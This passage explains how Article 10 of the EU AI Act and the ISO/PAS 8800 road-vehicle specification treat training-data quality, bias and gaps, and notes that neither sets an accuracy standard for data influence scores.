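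Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for possible biases and gaps in the data. The article does not mention influence analysis. It would cover the patients missing from the ventilator network's data even if nobody had calculated an influence score, because the data must represent the people on whom a hospital will use the system.

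ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, comes closest to the purpose of an influence investigation. It covers the whole life of a data set, including a safety analysis of how problems in the data could contribute to hazards. Influence scores could help with that analysis, but the specification does not appear to require them. None of these documents sets a standard of accuracy for influence scores, so a developer who relies on them has to explain to the assessor what they measure and how well they agree with the results of retraining.
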